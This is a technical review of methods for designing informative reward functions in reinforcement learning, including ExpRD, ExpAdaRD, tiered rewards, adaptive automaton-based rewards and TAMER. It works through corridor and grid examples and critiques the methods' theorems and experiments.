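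### Keeping the task intact

The score does not protect the original task, so ExpRD adds constraints. In every state, the target policy's action must beat each wrong action in the long run under the new reward. The margin must be at least as large as the smallest gap of any wrong action in that state under the original reward:

$$Q_\infty^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_\infty^\pi(s,a) + \min_{a'\ \text{wrong in}\ s} \bar\delta^*_\infty(s,a').$$

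The teacher also keeps every entry between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and allows non-zero entries only in the goal states $\mathcal{G}$ and a chosen set $\mathcal{Z}$ of other states. Problem P1 is to find the reward with the highest score under these conditions.

P1 is easy to solve because the target policy is fixed, which makes every gap and every long-run value a weighted sum of the reward's entries. The constraints are therefore linear and the score is concave, so standard optimisation software can find the best reward. A solution always exists because the original reward satisfies all the constraints.

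Requiring this margin is stricter than requiring invariance alone. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for "right" in state 2 leaves "right" optimal everywhere. But an agent in state 3 can now step back and collect the bonus one move later, when it is worth 0.9. This reduces the margin in state 3 from 1.539 to 0.639, so ExpRD would reject the reward. It would accept the bonus if the teacher also added a penalty of 0.9 for "left" in state 3, but the reward would then use two states instead of one.

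### Choosing which states carry a reward

In P1 someone has already chosen the states, perhaps an expert who knows the important subgoals. Problem P2 leaves this choice to the optimiser. If $g(\mathcal{Z})$ is the best score that P1 can achieve with the states in $\mathcal{Z}$, and $B$ is the number of states allowed besides the goal, P2 is

$$\max_{|\mathcal{Z}|\le B} g(\mathcal{Z}).$$

Problem P3 adds a term for prior knowledge, $\lambda D(\mathcal{Z}\cup\mathcal{G})$, where $D$ is the teacher's rating of the states. With $\lambda=0$, P3 reduces to P2. When $\lambda$ is very large, the rating alone determines which states to use, and the teacher only has to find the rewards.

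Trying every possible set soon becomes impractical. The ROOM grid has 48 cells besides the goal, which gives 1,712,304 possible sets of five. Devidze instead uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the state that raises the objective most until it has $B$ states. Choosing five states in ROOM this way requires solving P1 about 230 times.

The corridor is small enough to work out the first greedy choice by hand. With horizons 0 to 4 and a maximum reward of 10, the original reward's shortfalls add up to 11.57. The table gives the total remaining after the teacher adds the best possible reward in one more state.

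| State added | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining shortfall | 11.57 | 8.94 | 7.41 | 8.49 | 6.28 |

The algorithm would pick state 4. If the teacher adds only state 1, 2 or 3, the constraints rule out any bonus for "right" there, because an agent one state further on could step back to collect it. The teacher can still penalise "left", but this helps only in the state with the penalty. State 4 is next to the goal state, state 5, where extra rewards don't count towards the budget. The teacher can therefore give a reward of 5 for "right" in state 4 and a penalty of 4.5 for "left" in state 5, so that stepping back gains nothing. The bonus then brings the first reward one move closer for an agent in any of the first four states.

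A greedy algorithm can miss the best combination, and Devidze proves a limit on how much it can lose. Let $f$ be the improvement in the objective over the best reward that uses only the goal states. Then

$$f_{\text{greedy}} \ge \left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) f_{\text{best}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\kappa\, m}{M}\cdot\frac{d_{\min}^2}{d_{\max}^2+d_{\min}^2}.$$

For the theorem, Devidze modifies the score slightly by subtracting a multiple of the reward's squared size. The numbers $m$ and $M$ are lower and upper bounds on how sharply this modified score curves. At the best reward for any chosen set, $d_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the score's steepness in the chosen states and the goal states, and $d_{\min}$ is the least steepness in any state left out. The number $\kappa$, which is at most 1, measures how much room the constraints leave for adding a reward in a new state.

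$\rho$ cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees at most 63% of the best improvement, and at most 39% if $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are equal. It also requires a smooth score, but the hinge's slope jumps at its corner, so no finite $M$ exists if the optimiser can reach that corner. The theorem suits smooth alternatives such as an exponential penalty better than the hinge that Devidze uses in the main experiments. We must therefore rely mostly on experiments to tell whether the greedy algorithm works well with the hinge.

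### Results in ROOM

In Devidze's test in ROOM, one move in ten went in a direction the agent had not chosen. The discount factor was 0.95. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 trained on each designed reward in episodes of at most 50 steps. Devidze averaged the results over 40 runs. ExpRD used horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

For comparison, Devidze also set a reward by hand, using five subgoals: the four doorways between rooms and the centre of one room. At each subgoal, one optimal action gave a reward of 1 and the other actions gave −1. Another version used the optimal state values under this hand-set reward as potentials for shaping the original reward.

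The table shows how many training episodes the agent needed for its average return, measured with the original reward, to reach a given share of the full return. The score is ExpRD's criterion averaged over states and horizons.

| Reward | States with a reward | Score | Episodes to 25% | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.156 | 1,688 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
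| Optimal-value shaping | 49 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hand-set, five subgoals | 6 | −0.112 | 1,010 | never | never |
| Shaping with values from the hand-set reward | 49 | −0.080 | 35 | 79 | 146 |
| ExpRD, same five subgoals | 6 | −0.107 | 49 | 773 | 14,252 |
| ExpRD, three states it chose | 4 | −0.084 | 177 | 474 | 1,514 |
| ExpRD, five states it chose | 6 | −0.071 | 37 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, all states | 49 | 0 | 9 | 48 | 90 |

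The hand-set reward changed the task. In the worst state, the policy that was optimal under it chose an action worth 4.84 less than the best one, measured by the original reward. The fault resembles the pacing in the corridor. If every move went as intended, an agent that stepped back and forth through a doorway could collect 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 10.26, while reaching the goal earns at most 10.

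With the same five subgoals, ExpRD removed this fault, and the agent reached 75% of the full return in 773 episodes instead of 6,752. But the last part of training was hardly faster, and reaching 95% took 14,252 episodes, only about 30% fewer than with the original reward. Subgoals that look sensible to a person can therefore be a poor use of a small budget, even with the best rewards for them.

Letting the algorithm choose the states helped much more. With five states of its own choosing, the agent reached 95% about 25 times faster than with the original reward, and with three states about 14 times faster. The algorithm picked doorways, even though it had no information about which states a person would consider important. The agent with three chosen states needed roughly a ninth as many episodes to reach 95% as the agent with the five preselected subgoals, so Devidze's description of their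 results as comparable understates the difference late in training.

Keeping the reward sparse still slowed learning considerably. Learning took 15 episodes with optimal-value shaping and 822 with the best sparse reward. It took 146 with shaping based on values from the faulty hand-set reward, which did not require the designer to solve the original task. The faulty reward was safe to use this way because potential-based shaping preserves the original task's optimal policies whatever the potentials are. In this test, a designer who does not need a readable reward would have little reason to prefer the sparse versions of ExpRD.

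The score predicted learning speed only roughly, which is consistent with Devidze's description of the criterion as a useful indicator. Optimal-value shaping and ExpRD with all states both scored 0, but one needed 15 episodes to reach 95% and the other 90. One possible reason is that Devidze's set of horizons leaves out $h=0$, so a reward can score 0 even if the right action does not have the highest immediate reward. Shaping with values from the hand-set reward also scored slightly worse than ExpRD with five chosen states, but led to much faster learning.

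Devidze also varied the criterion, testing four versions of the hinge, a linear penalty, an exponential penalty, and two other sets of horizons, 1 to 20 and 10 to 20. ExpRD's rewards remained effective in all the tests, so the speed-up in ROOM did not depend on one formula.

### Larger problems and LineK

P1 has one variable for every state-action pair, which makes it impractical for very large problems. Devidze therefore groups similar states into blocks. The teacher builds a small model by averaging the rewards and transition probabilities within each block, runs ExpRD on this model, and gives every state the reward of its block.

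Grouping loses information, so a policy that is optimal under the resulting reward may be slightly worse than optimal in the original task. Devidze shows that, under certain conditions on the blocks, the loss from any state is at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in original reward between two states in the same block for the same action. To find $\epsilon_T$, the teacher compares two such states' probabilities of moving to each block and adds up the differences.

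The test environment for this version, LineK, is a line from 0 to 1. The agent has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2, carry it to the goal between 0.9 and 1, and then choose "right" to earn a reward of 10. Each move covers about 0.075, and one action in ten is replaced by a different one chosen at random. The teacher used a model with 40 states, which divided the line into blocks of length 0.05 and tracked whether the agent had the key. The Q-learner used a finer division.

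The agent did not learn the task with the original reward. It learned substantially better with ExpRD, using either five chosen blocks or all 40, and with shaping based on the small model's optimal values. With five blocks, ExpRD gave a high reward for picking up the key. An agent cannot collect this reward repeatedly, because it keeps the key after picking it up.

The theorem does not explain this success. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a maximum reward of 10, the bound equals $800\,\epsilon_R + 38{,}000\,\epsilon_T$. No policy in LineK can lose more than 10, so the bound is useful only if $\epsilon_T$ is below about 0.0003. But $\epsilon_T$ is far larger, because moving right from two points in the same block can lead to different blocks. From 0.50 the agent lands between 0.565 and 0.585, and from 0.549 it lands between 0.614 and 0.634. The experiment suggests that coarse models can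 work well in practice, but one example does not show how coarse they can be.

### Other ways to measure a fast reward

ExpRD's use of limited horizons builds partly on *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003), which proposed the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent has to make before the rewards give it accurate feedback. With a short reward horizon, an agent can concentrate its exploration on a critical region, a set of states such that any policy that does well there does well in the whole task. Laud and DeJong gave an algorithm whose learning time depends on the size of this region, not of the whole environment. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a grid with random moves and on two-legged walking, and found that shorter reward horizons led to faster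 learning.

Their work explains why shaping can help, whereas ExpRD turns a similar idea into a score that a computer can maximise. The score also covers several horizons at once. In corridor state 3, for example, the original reward already separates the two actions at $h=2$, but the hinge still counts the shortfalls at $h=0$ and $h=1$.

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured short-sightedness by the "subjective discount", the lowest value the discount factor can fall to while the target policy remains optimal. When it is low, an agent can find the right actions while giving little weight to the future. They combined it with the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

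The corridor shows why a designer needs both measures. Under the original reward, "right" is optimal for every discount factor above zero, but the gap in state 1 falls from 0.656 at a discount factor of 0.9 to only 0.013 at 0.2. A learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily miss a gap that small.

Sowerby and colleagues design a reward by solving a linear program. The program keeps all rewards between −1 and 1 and maximizes the margin by which the target action is better than every other action, at both the real discount factor and a lower one. They then look for the lowest discount factor that still leaves a margin of at least 0.01. Like ExpRD, this method requires the target policy and the environment's transition probabilities.

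The first experiment tested how much the choice of reward matters on a small grid with a goal and a lava cell. Of about ten million randomly generated rewards, 5,000 made the target policy optimal. Q-learners trained on these 5,000 rewards differed widely in how often they preferred the right action. Rewards with a lower subjective discount usually led to faster learning, but among the rewards from the linear program, an intermediate subjective discount worked best.

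On this grid, a reward from the linear program did modestly better than a sensible hand-written one. The usual reward is −0.04 per step, +1 at the goal and −1 for lava. With it, the agent preferred the correct action in 83,666 of 100,000 steps. With the linear program's reward, it did so in 88,364, about 6% more.

Sowerby and colleagues found larger differences in a corridor of 60 states. A penalty for every step led to faster learning than a reward given only at the goal, because the penalty makes a Q-learner whose table starts at zero avoid actions it has already tried. They also added 19 evenly spaced subgoals. When all subgoals gave the same reward, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the linear program set the subgoal rewards, they increased towards the goal and the agent learned faster. A reward with a different value in every state worked well if the linear program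 produced it, but one with almost no action gap did much worse.

These results support ExpRD's assumptions that subgoals need carefully chosen values and that a dense reward does not guarantee fast learning. They also show a limit of ExpRD's score, which ignores the learner's starting values even though the benefit of a step penalty depends on them.

Methods of this kind have a practical drawback, according to Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*. ExpRD requires a solved decision problem with known transitions and a reference reward, which designers often lack. They make a similar criticism of the linear program, although three of the four researchers had developed it. Their alternative asks the designer only to sort the states into tiers from worst to best. All states in a tier have the same reward, and for more than three tiers the values must satisfy

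$$r_1 < \frac{r_2}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_3}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \dots < \frac{r_k}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1}} \le 0.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up a reward collected forever. The inequality makes moving to a better tier more attractive than staying put indefinitely, and falling to a worse one less attractive. The designer can choose the numbers without knowing what any action does.

Tiered rewards have a different guarantee from ExpRD's, because there may be no original reward to preserve. For tasks with goals and obstacles, Zhou and colleagues call one policy better than another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs between the two policies. They prove that no policy is better in this sense than one that is optimal under a tiered reward. Ranking the rewards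 correctly does not guarantee this. They sampled 1,000 rewards for a small grid in which lava had a lower reward than ordinary cells and the goal had the highest, and 90.5% of them led to policies that were worse than some other policy.

They tested the method on the flag-collecting grid of Ng, Harada and Russell, with one tier for each number of flags collected and one for the goal. Q-learners trained on the tiered reward learned faster than those with a step penalty. Using the tier values as potentials gave much worse results, at least when the Q-table started at zero. The potentials were negative, so an agent earned a small positive reward just for staying in the same tier.

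The tiered reward also led to the fastest overall learning in three visual grid tasks with PPO, judged by each task's own reward. In a task with four rooms, it was slower at first than tier-based shaping, and using more than five tiers made it worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the reward values. With a discount factor of 0.9, each tier below the first negative one needs a penalty more than ten times as large as the tier above. For example, five tiers could have the values 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1 and −111.1. When these values are rescaled to between −1 and 0, the best tiers are almost indistinguishable.

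Tiered rewards therefore take much less work to design than ExpRD's, but they require a useful ranking of the states and usually assign a penalty to every state except the goal. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a step penalty and tier-based shaping, not with ExpRD, so their results do not show how much more slowly an agent learns when the designer has not solved the task first.

### The same optimisation with other aims

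Others besides a teacher might choose rewards to produce a particular policy. In policy teaching, which Zhang and Parkes studied in 2008, an outside party offers an agent incentives to behave as that party wishes. In reward poisoning, an attacker manipulates an agent's rewards. Ma and colleagues in 2019, and Rakhsha and colleagues in 2020 and 2021, formulated such attacks as optimisation problems, and Devidze built ExpRD on their approach.

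Attackers and teachers face similar constraints, since both need a chosen policy to be optimal by some margin, but they have different objectives. An attacker wants to make only a small change to the reward and is not much concerned with how quickly the agent learns. A teacher may change the reward a great deal to speed up learning, as long as the original task remains intact.

In the corridor, an attacker who wants the agent to turn back in state 3 only has to add slightly more than the gap, 1.539, to the reward for "left" there. ExpRD's strict margin ensures that the smallest such change in any state is at least as large under the designed reward as under the original. Devidze notes that a reward with few non-zero entries is also easier to check for tampering.

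### Why not demonstrate the solution?

In ROOM, a software agent that copied the teacher's optimal policy would need no training episodes, while an agent trained with the best sparse reward needed 822 to reach 95% of the full return, not counting the work of solving the task beforehand. If the only aim is a software agent that can do a task like ROOM, copying the policy is more direct than designing a reward with ExpRD.

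Human learners, Devidze's main case, cannot copy a table of actions. A demonstration shows them what to do along one route, while a reward can also give feedback on mistakes made elsewhere. This advantage is plausible, but a sparse reward gives feedback in only a few places. The experiments also provide little evidence about people, who do not start with a table of zeros or practise a route thousands of times. Devidze lists studies with human learners, for example on surgical simulators, as future work.

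Some robot tasks come with a list of subgoals but no reward values for them, and P1 can find values that do not create loops. In ROOM, ExpRD repaired the hand-set reward without changing its subgoals, which supports this use. The teacher still needs the optimal action values to set up the constraints. Devidze suggests using estimates when exact values are unavailable, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

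Devidze also argues that people can check a sparse reward more easily. If only five states and the goal carry rewards, a reviewer in ROOM has to inspect at most 24 numbers instead of 196. This matters if the reward will be used beyond a single training run, for instance because several learners will use it or someone else has to approve it. A demonstration cannot replace such a reward, though a reviewer could also inspect the policy itself.

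The LineK experiment may offer a better reason to use ExpRD with software agents. The teacher solved only a rough model with 40 states, and the learner trained in the full environment with a finer view of its position. An agent that copied the teacher's policy would have to act the same way at every position within a block of the rough model, while the learner could vary its actions there. Devidze compared different rewards but did not test an agent that copied the policy, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

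## Rewards redesigned to fit the learner's current policy

ExpRD's reward is the same for every learner, but a teacher who can see the learner's policy could design rewards to correct the actions this learner still gets wrong. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla developed ExpAdaRD for such a teacher in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### Scoring a reward by the learner's next update

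The most direct way to score a reward is to let the learner train on it for one update and then check how good its policy has become. If $\theta$ stands for the learner's parameters and $\phi$ for the numbers that define the reward, the score is

$$I_L(R_\phi) = J\left(\pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = L(\theta, R_\phi).$$

This is a bi-level optimisation problem. The outer problem is to choose a reward, and the inner problem is the training that follows from that choice. The function $J$ grades a policy using the target policy's advantages under the original reward, $A^T$:

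$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^T(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A^T(s,a).$$

Here $\mu^T(s)$ is how often the target policy visits state $s$. If the target policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so the best possible grade is 0. In state 3 of the corridor, where "left" has an advantage of −1.539, a learner that goes left 30% of the time scores −0.46. The grade is only a proxy for the learner's return, which depends on the states the learner itself visits.

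Computing $I_L$ directly would require the teacher to know the learning algorithm and rerun the update for every candidate reward. Devidze and colleagues avoid this by working out the effect of one update for a simple learner. This learner keeps a score $\theta(s,a)$ for each action in each state and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}.$$

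One policy-gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes each score by

$$\Delta\theta(s,a) = \alpha\,\mu^L(s)\,\pi^L(a \mid s)\,A^L_{R,h}(s,a).$$

$\mu^L(s)$ is how often the learner visits the state. $A^L_{R,h}(s,a)$ is how much better the action looks than the learner's average behaviour when the learner adds up the designed reward over a limited horizon $h$. The grade $J$, in turn, responds to a small change in a score at the rate

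$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(s,a)} = \mu^T(s)\,\pi^L(a \mid s)\left[A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)\right],$$

where $A^T(s,\pi^L)$ is the average of $A^T$ over the learner's own choice of actions. Multiplying each change by its rate, adding up the results and dropping the constant $\alpha$ gives the criterion that ExpAdaRD uses:

$$I_h(R) = \sum_s \mu^T(s)\,\mu^L(s)\sum_a \pi^L(a \mid s)^2\left[A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)\right]A^L_{R,h}(s,a).$$

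The formula no longer includes the learning algorithm, so the teacher needs only the learner's policy, the target policy and the original reward. However, the formula is an approximation that is accurate for small updates, and its derivation covers just one kind of learner. Devidze and colleagues still propose the criterion as a general measure for learners that look ahead by different amounts. Agents that design their own rewards use similar derivatives, but without a target policy.

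In practice they use a simpler version, which they call $h=1$. It replaces $A^L_{R,h}(s,a)$ with $R(s,a) - R(s,\pi^L)$, the action's immediate reward minus the learner's average immediate reward in that state. They define a horizon of $h$ to include $h+1$ moves, so this version actually corresponds to $h=0$. They argue that a short horizon produces stronger reward signals, and suggest summing the criterion over several horizons when the learners are of different types.

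| Factor in the simple version | What it measures | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu^T(s)$ | how often the target policy visits the state | the state lies off the target policy's route |
| $\mu^L(s)$ | how often the learner visits the state | the learner rarely gets there |
| $\pi^L(a \mid s)^2$ | how often the learner tries the action, squared | the learner almost never tries it |
| $A^T(s,a) - A^T(s,\pi^L)$ | how much better the action is than the learner's average | the learner already does about as well |
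| $R(s,a) - R(s,\pi^L)$ | how much better the designed reward makes the action look | the reward treats the actions alike |

The product of the last two factors is positive, and so raises the score, when the designed reward favours an action that really is better than the learner's average or penalises one that is worse. The probability is squared because the learner receives an action's reward only when it tries the action, and because a change in a rare action's softmax input changes its probability only slightly.

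### Which mistakes receive attention

Suppose the designed reward in state 3 of the corridor is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and set aside for now whether the constraints would allow it. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of going right. On average, the learner's actions have an advantage of $-1.539(1-p)$ and an immediate reward of $2p-1$. Leaving out the visit frequencies, "right" therefore contributes

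$$p^2 \times 1.539(1-p) \times 2(1-p),$$

and "left" contributes

$$(1-p)^2 \times (-1.539p) \times (-2p).$$

The two are equal, and together they come to

$$4 \times 1.539 \times p^2(1-p)^2.$$

| Learner's probability of "right" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 3's contribution to the score | 0.050 | 0.271 | 0.385 | 0.271 | 0.050 |

The score is highest when the learner is undecided. It is low for a learner that already goes right nine times in ten, which makes sense because that learner has little left to gain. But it is just as low for a learner that goes left nine times in ten, which has the most to learn, because that learner rarely tries going right and so rarely receives the reward for it. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update would raise its probability of going right from 0.1 to about 0.103, while an undecided learner would go from 0.5 to 0.525.

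The criterion is therefore accurate for the next update, but it can undervalue a reward that would break a firm habit over many updates. Devidze and colleagues do not discuss this effect, though it matters for learners with bad habits, which an adaptive teacher is meant to help.

The low weight does no harm if every state has its own reward values and the teacher can choose them freely. The teacher can then maximise each state's contribution separately, and will favour "right" in state 3 however small that contribution is. The low weight matters when several states have to share a value. For example, two cells in one block might be visited equally often and have the same gap of 1.539 between the two actions, with "right" correct in the first cell and wrong in the second. If the learner is undecided in the first cell and goes right nine times in ten in the second, favouring "right" contributes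 0.385 in the first cell and −0.050 in the second. The teacher therefore favours "right", which helps in the first cell, even though the learner is making its worst mistake in the second.

Once the learner has mostly mastered the first cell, the teacher's preference may change. This change adapts the reward to the learner, but it could also undo some of what the learner has just learned.

### What the teacher may change

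ExpAdaRD's invariance constraints are slightly stricter than ExpRD's. If a wrong action was worse by 3 under the original reward, it must be worse by at least 3 under the new one, whereas ExpRD uses the smallest gap in a state as the margin for every wrong action there. The stricter constraints guarantee invariance when the target policy is optimal. The +1 and −1 in state 3 would violate them unless the teacher also penalised stepping back from state 4.

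A second set of constraints keeps the reward readable by grouping states, either into blocks of cells or with a small decision tree, and allowing only one reward value per action in each group.

With the learner's policy fixed, the criterion is a weighted sum of the reward values, and the constraints are linear. The teacher can therefore find the best reward with a linear program, but has to solve a new one at every revision. ExpRD's hinge stops increasing once a gap is large enough, whereas doubling every value in an ExpAdaRD reward doubles its score. ExpAdaRD's optimiser therefore raises the values to the maximum the teacher has set, unless another constraint prevents it.

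### Convergence in a simplified setting

Devidze and colleagues prove that a learner can reach the target behaviour in $O(|A|)$ rounds, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The proof drops the invariance constraints and the grouping of states, and only caps each reward at $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. It also assumes a very simple learner, which in each round picks the action with the highest designed reward in every state, breaking ties at random.

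Since nothing links the states, the teacher can treat each one separately. At first the learner chooses uniformly among all actions. The criterion then gives $+R_{\max}$ to every action whose advantage is at least average and $-R_{\max}$ to the rest, which the learner drops. The next average covers only the remaining actions, so it is higher, and at least one more action falls below it. With advantages of 0, −1, −2 and −9, for example, the first average is −3, so the learner drops only the last action. The next average is −1, which removes the third action, and the one after that is −0.5, which removes the second. Because each round removes at least one action, four actions take at most three rounds.

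The written proof needs a small correction. Once the learner has dropped an action, the action's probability is zero and its reward no longer affects the criterion. The proof's formula then sets that reward to $+R_{\max}$, but the argument assumes that the old penalty stays. Applied literally, the formula would bring dropped actions back. In the corridor, the learner would go right everywhere after one round. Every reward would then score 0, so both actions would receive $+R_{\max}$ and the learner would return to choosing at random. The argument works if the teacher changes a reward only when the change affects the score.

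The theorem also covers imperfect teachers. The learner converges to the policy that picks the action with the highest advantage under the target policy, which can be nearly optimal even if the target policy is not.

The result does not show that adapting the reward speeds up learning, because in the same setting a fixed reward of $+R_{\max}$ for the best action and $-R_{\max}$ for all others would bring this learner to the same policy in one round. The learner also does not have to explore, since it sees the reward of every action in every state from the start. Adaptation could have an advantage only under the constraints that the theorem leaves out, which can prevent the teacher from marking every correct action at once.

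### Experiments with different starting policies

The experiments do include those constraints. Devidze and colleagues used versions of ROOM and LineK with REINFORCE learners. The learners kept a table of scores and trained in episodes of at most 30 steps. The target policy was optimal for the original reward.

In ROOM, an unintended action replaced the learner's choice 5% of the time. The teacher divided the grid into nine blocks plus the goal cell, so it had 40 values to set, one for each of four actions in each of ten groups. In this version of LineK, the line was a chain of separate positions, and 10% of actions were random. A small tree sorted the states into five groups according to whether the learner had the key and whether it stood at the key or the goal. With three actions per group, the teacher had 15 values to set.

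Each environment had two tests. In the first, every run started with a learner that chose all actions with equal probability. The second used learners with five different starting policies, each prone to mistakes in different states. In ROOM, these learners chose a wrong action with probability 0.5 at various doorways between rooms. In LineK, they did so with probability 0.7 in various states. The results are averages over 40 runs in ROOM and 30 in LineK.

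The experiments compared ExpAdaRD with three fixed rewards. The first was the original reward. The second tested whether the constraints alone help, since the teacher chose it to satisfy all of them but used no informativeness criterion. The teacher chose the third using ExpRD's criterion.

Learners trained with ExpAdaRD converged fastest in both environments. In ROOM, ExpAdaRD's lead was larger with the five different starting policies than with the uniform learner, as expected if fitting the reward to the learner helps. Devidze and colleagues plot learning curves but do not report how many episodes each method needed, so there is no number to compare with the 25-fold speed-up of ExpRD's Q-learner.

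The designed rewards changed with the learner. In ROOM, the teacher soon assigned large values, and after 1,000 episodes it was mainly rewarding "up" and "right", the directions toward the goal. Later rewards differed between learners. Devidze and colleagues show them for three learners at up to 200,000 episodes.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from revising the reward. ExpRD's reward differs from ExpAdaRD's both in its criterion and in staying fixed, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A more direct test would use ExpAdaRD's criterion once, to design a reward for the learner's starting policy, and then keep that reward fixed. The size of the rewards may also have contributed, because ExpAdaRD's criterion favours large values, and for a REINFORCE learner larger rewards have much the same effect as a higher learning rate. All the methods used the same learning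 rate, so it was not adjusted to offset this effect.

Another experiment suggests that the reward does not have to follow the learner's policy closely. In the main tests, the learner updated its policy after every two episodes and the teacher revised the reward after every five. Devidze and colleagues also tried revising the reward every 100 and every 1,000 episodes. Performance stayed about the same overall and varied less between runs. Over 200,000 episodes, an interval of 1,000 means solving 200 linear programs instead of 40,000, which takes much less computation.

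The tests did not include shaping with the optimal state values, which would break the grouping constraints. As with ExpRD, the case for the method therefore depends on wanting a reward with a simple structure.

Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are small, and suggest using coarse models to extend the method to continuous ones. They chose the blocks and the tree by hand and kept them fixed throughout training. The criterion might help a teacher find a better grouping automatically, but they have not tested this. They warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable, and note that there is little theory about when this happens.

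### Adapting without a solution

A designer who doesn't know the optimal policy can also adapt the reward by watching how far the learner gets. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) uses this approach. The designer describes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "collect the orange and blue flags, in either order, without touching the yellow one". Software turns the description into an automaton, a diagram of the task's stages.

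Each stage has a distance from completion. In the flag task, the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after touching either required flag, and 0 after touching both. Touching the yellow flag leads to a dead end with a distance of 15. The basic reward for a move is how much it reduces the distance, so each required flag earns 1.

This reward can favour leaving the task unfinished. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, an agent can reach the blue flag in 10 steps, but then has too little time to fetch the orange one. It can also reach the orange flag in 16 steps and the blue one 4 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first plan is worth $0.9^9 = 0.39$ and the second $0.9^{15} + 0.9^{19} = 0.34$, so the agent gets a higher return by fetching only the blue flag.

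Adding a penalty for every step without progress makes things worse. The best of the three policies in the example is then to walk straight into the yellow flag, because this ends the episode and the penalties after 5 steps.

The adaptive version checks the learner's success rate at regular intervals. If the rate is too low, it adds a constant to the distance of the most advanced stage the learner has reached and of every stage further from completion. Suppose the learner has learned to stop at the blue flag and the constant is 100. The distances become 102 at the start and 101 after one flag, while completion stays at 0. The first flag still earns 1, but the second now earns 101. Finishing the task is now worth 13.85, while stopping at one flag is still worth 0.39. In the version with a step penalty, each revision also shrinks the penalty.

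ExpAdaRD's teacher must keep the optimal policy the same every time it revises the reward. Kwon and colleagues instead revise the reward because its optimal policy is wrong, and they continue until that policy is right. They prove that after some number of revisions, an optimal policy under the new reward gets as far through the task as any policy can. The theorem does not cover how quickly a learner finds that policy.

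They tested the method on two grid tasks, a task with floating balls to touch in order, and a simulated running robot. Each task had a deterministic version, a noisy version, and one in which some subgoal was impossible, such as delivering coffee to a blocked office. They measured the task completion rate and a return that gave 1 for each subgoal. The baselines were other automaton-based methods combined with potential-based shaping. Over ten trials per method, the adaptive rewards generally led to faster learning and better final policies, and the variant with a shrinking step penalty did best overall.

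The difference was clearest in the impossible tasks, where the baselines failed to learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to potentials that do not distinguish a good ending from a bad one. The invariance theorem suggests another reason. If the original reward is given only for completing the task and no agent can complete it, all policies are equally good, and they remain so under potential-based shaping. An agent then has no lasting incentive to do as much of the task as possible.

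The adaptive method did worse than two of the baselines in the noisy version of the office task. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the agent got stuck fetching coffee from the nearest machine, which made the rest of its route longer. A designer who knew the optimal policy could have seen that this machine was the wrong choice, but the automaton records only that the agent has coffee.

Longer intervals between reward revisions delayed learning when a subgoal was impossible, but helped when the agent could complete the task, because it had more time to explore before the reward changed.

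## People and language models as teachers

Kwon and colleagues' adaptive method doesn't need an optimal policy, but the designer still has to describe the task in formal logic. A person who can provide neither may still be able to watch an agent and tell good behaviour from bad. A language model can turn a plain description of a task into a reward program. People and language models can both teach without solving the task first, but their rewards are not guaranteed to leave the task unchanged.

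### Learning from a trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent receives no other reward. It learns to predict the trainer's signal for each action in each state, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. If the agent keeps its predictions $\hat H(s,a)$ in a table, a signal $h$ changes them by

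$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\left[h - \hat H(s,a)\right].$$

This is the Q-learning update with a discount factor of 0. The agent can ignore an action's later consequences because the trainer has already considered them when judging it. In the corridor, one approval of "right" in state 1 is enough for the agent to start preferring that action, whereas a Q-learner needs five successful runs.

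The agent makes no update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied. It also doesn't take random actions to explore. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the agent's prediction for that action eventually falls below its prediction for another, which the agent then tries. This works as long as the trainer knows that a better action exists.

People react too slowly to judge single actions in a fast task. In Knox and Stone's version of Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed each signal referred to something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that interval equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

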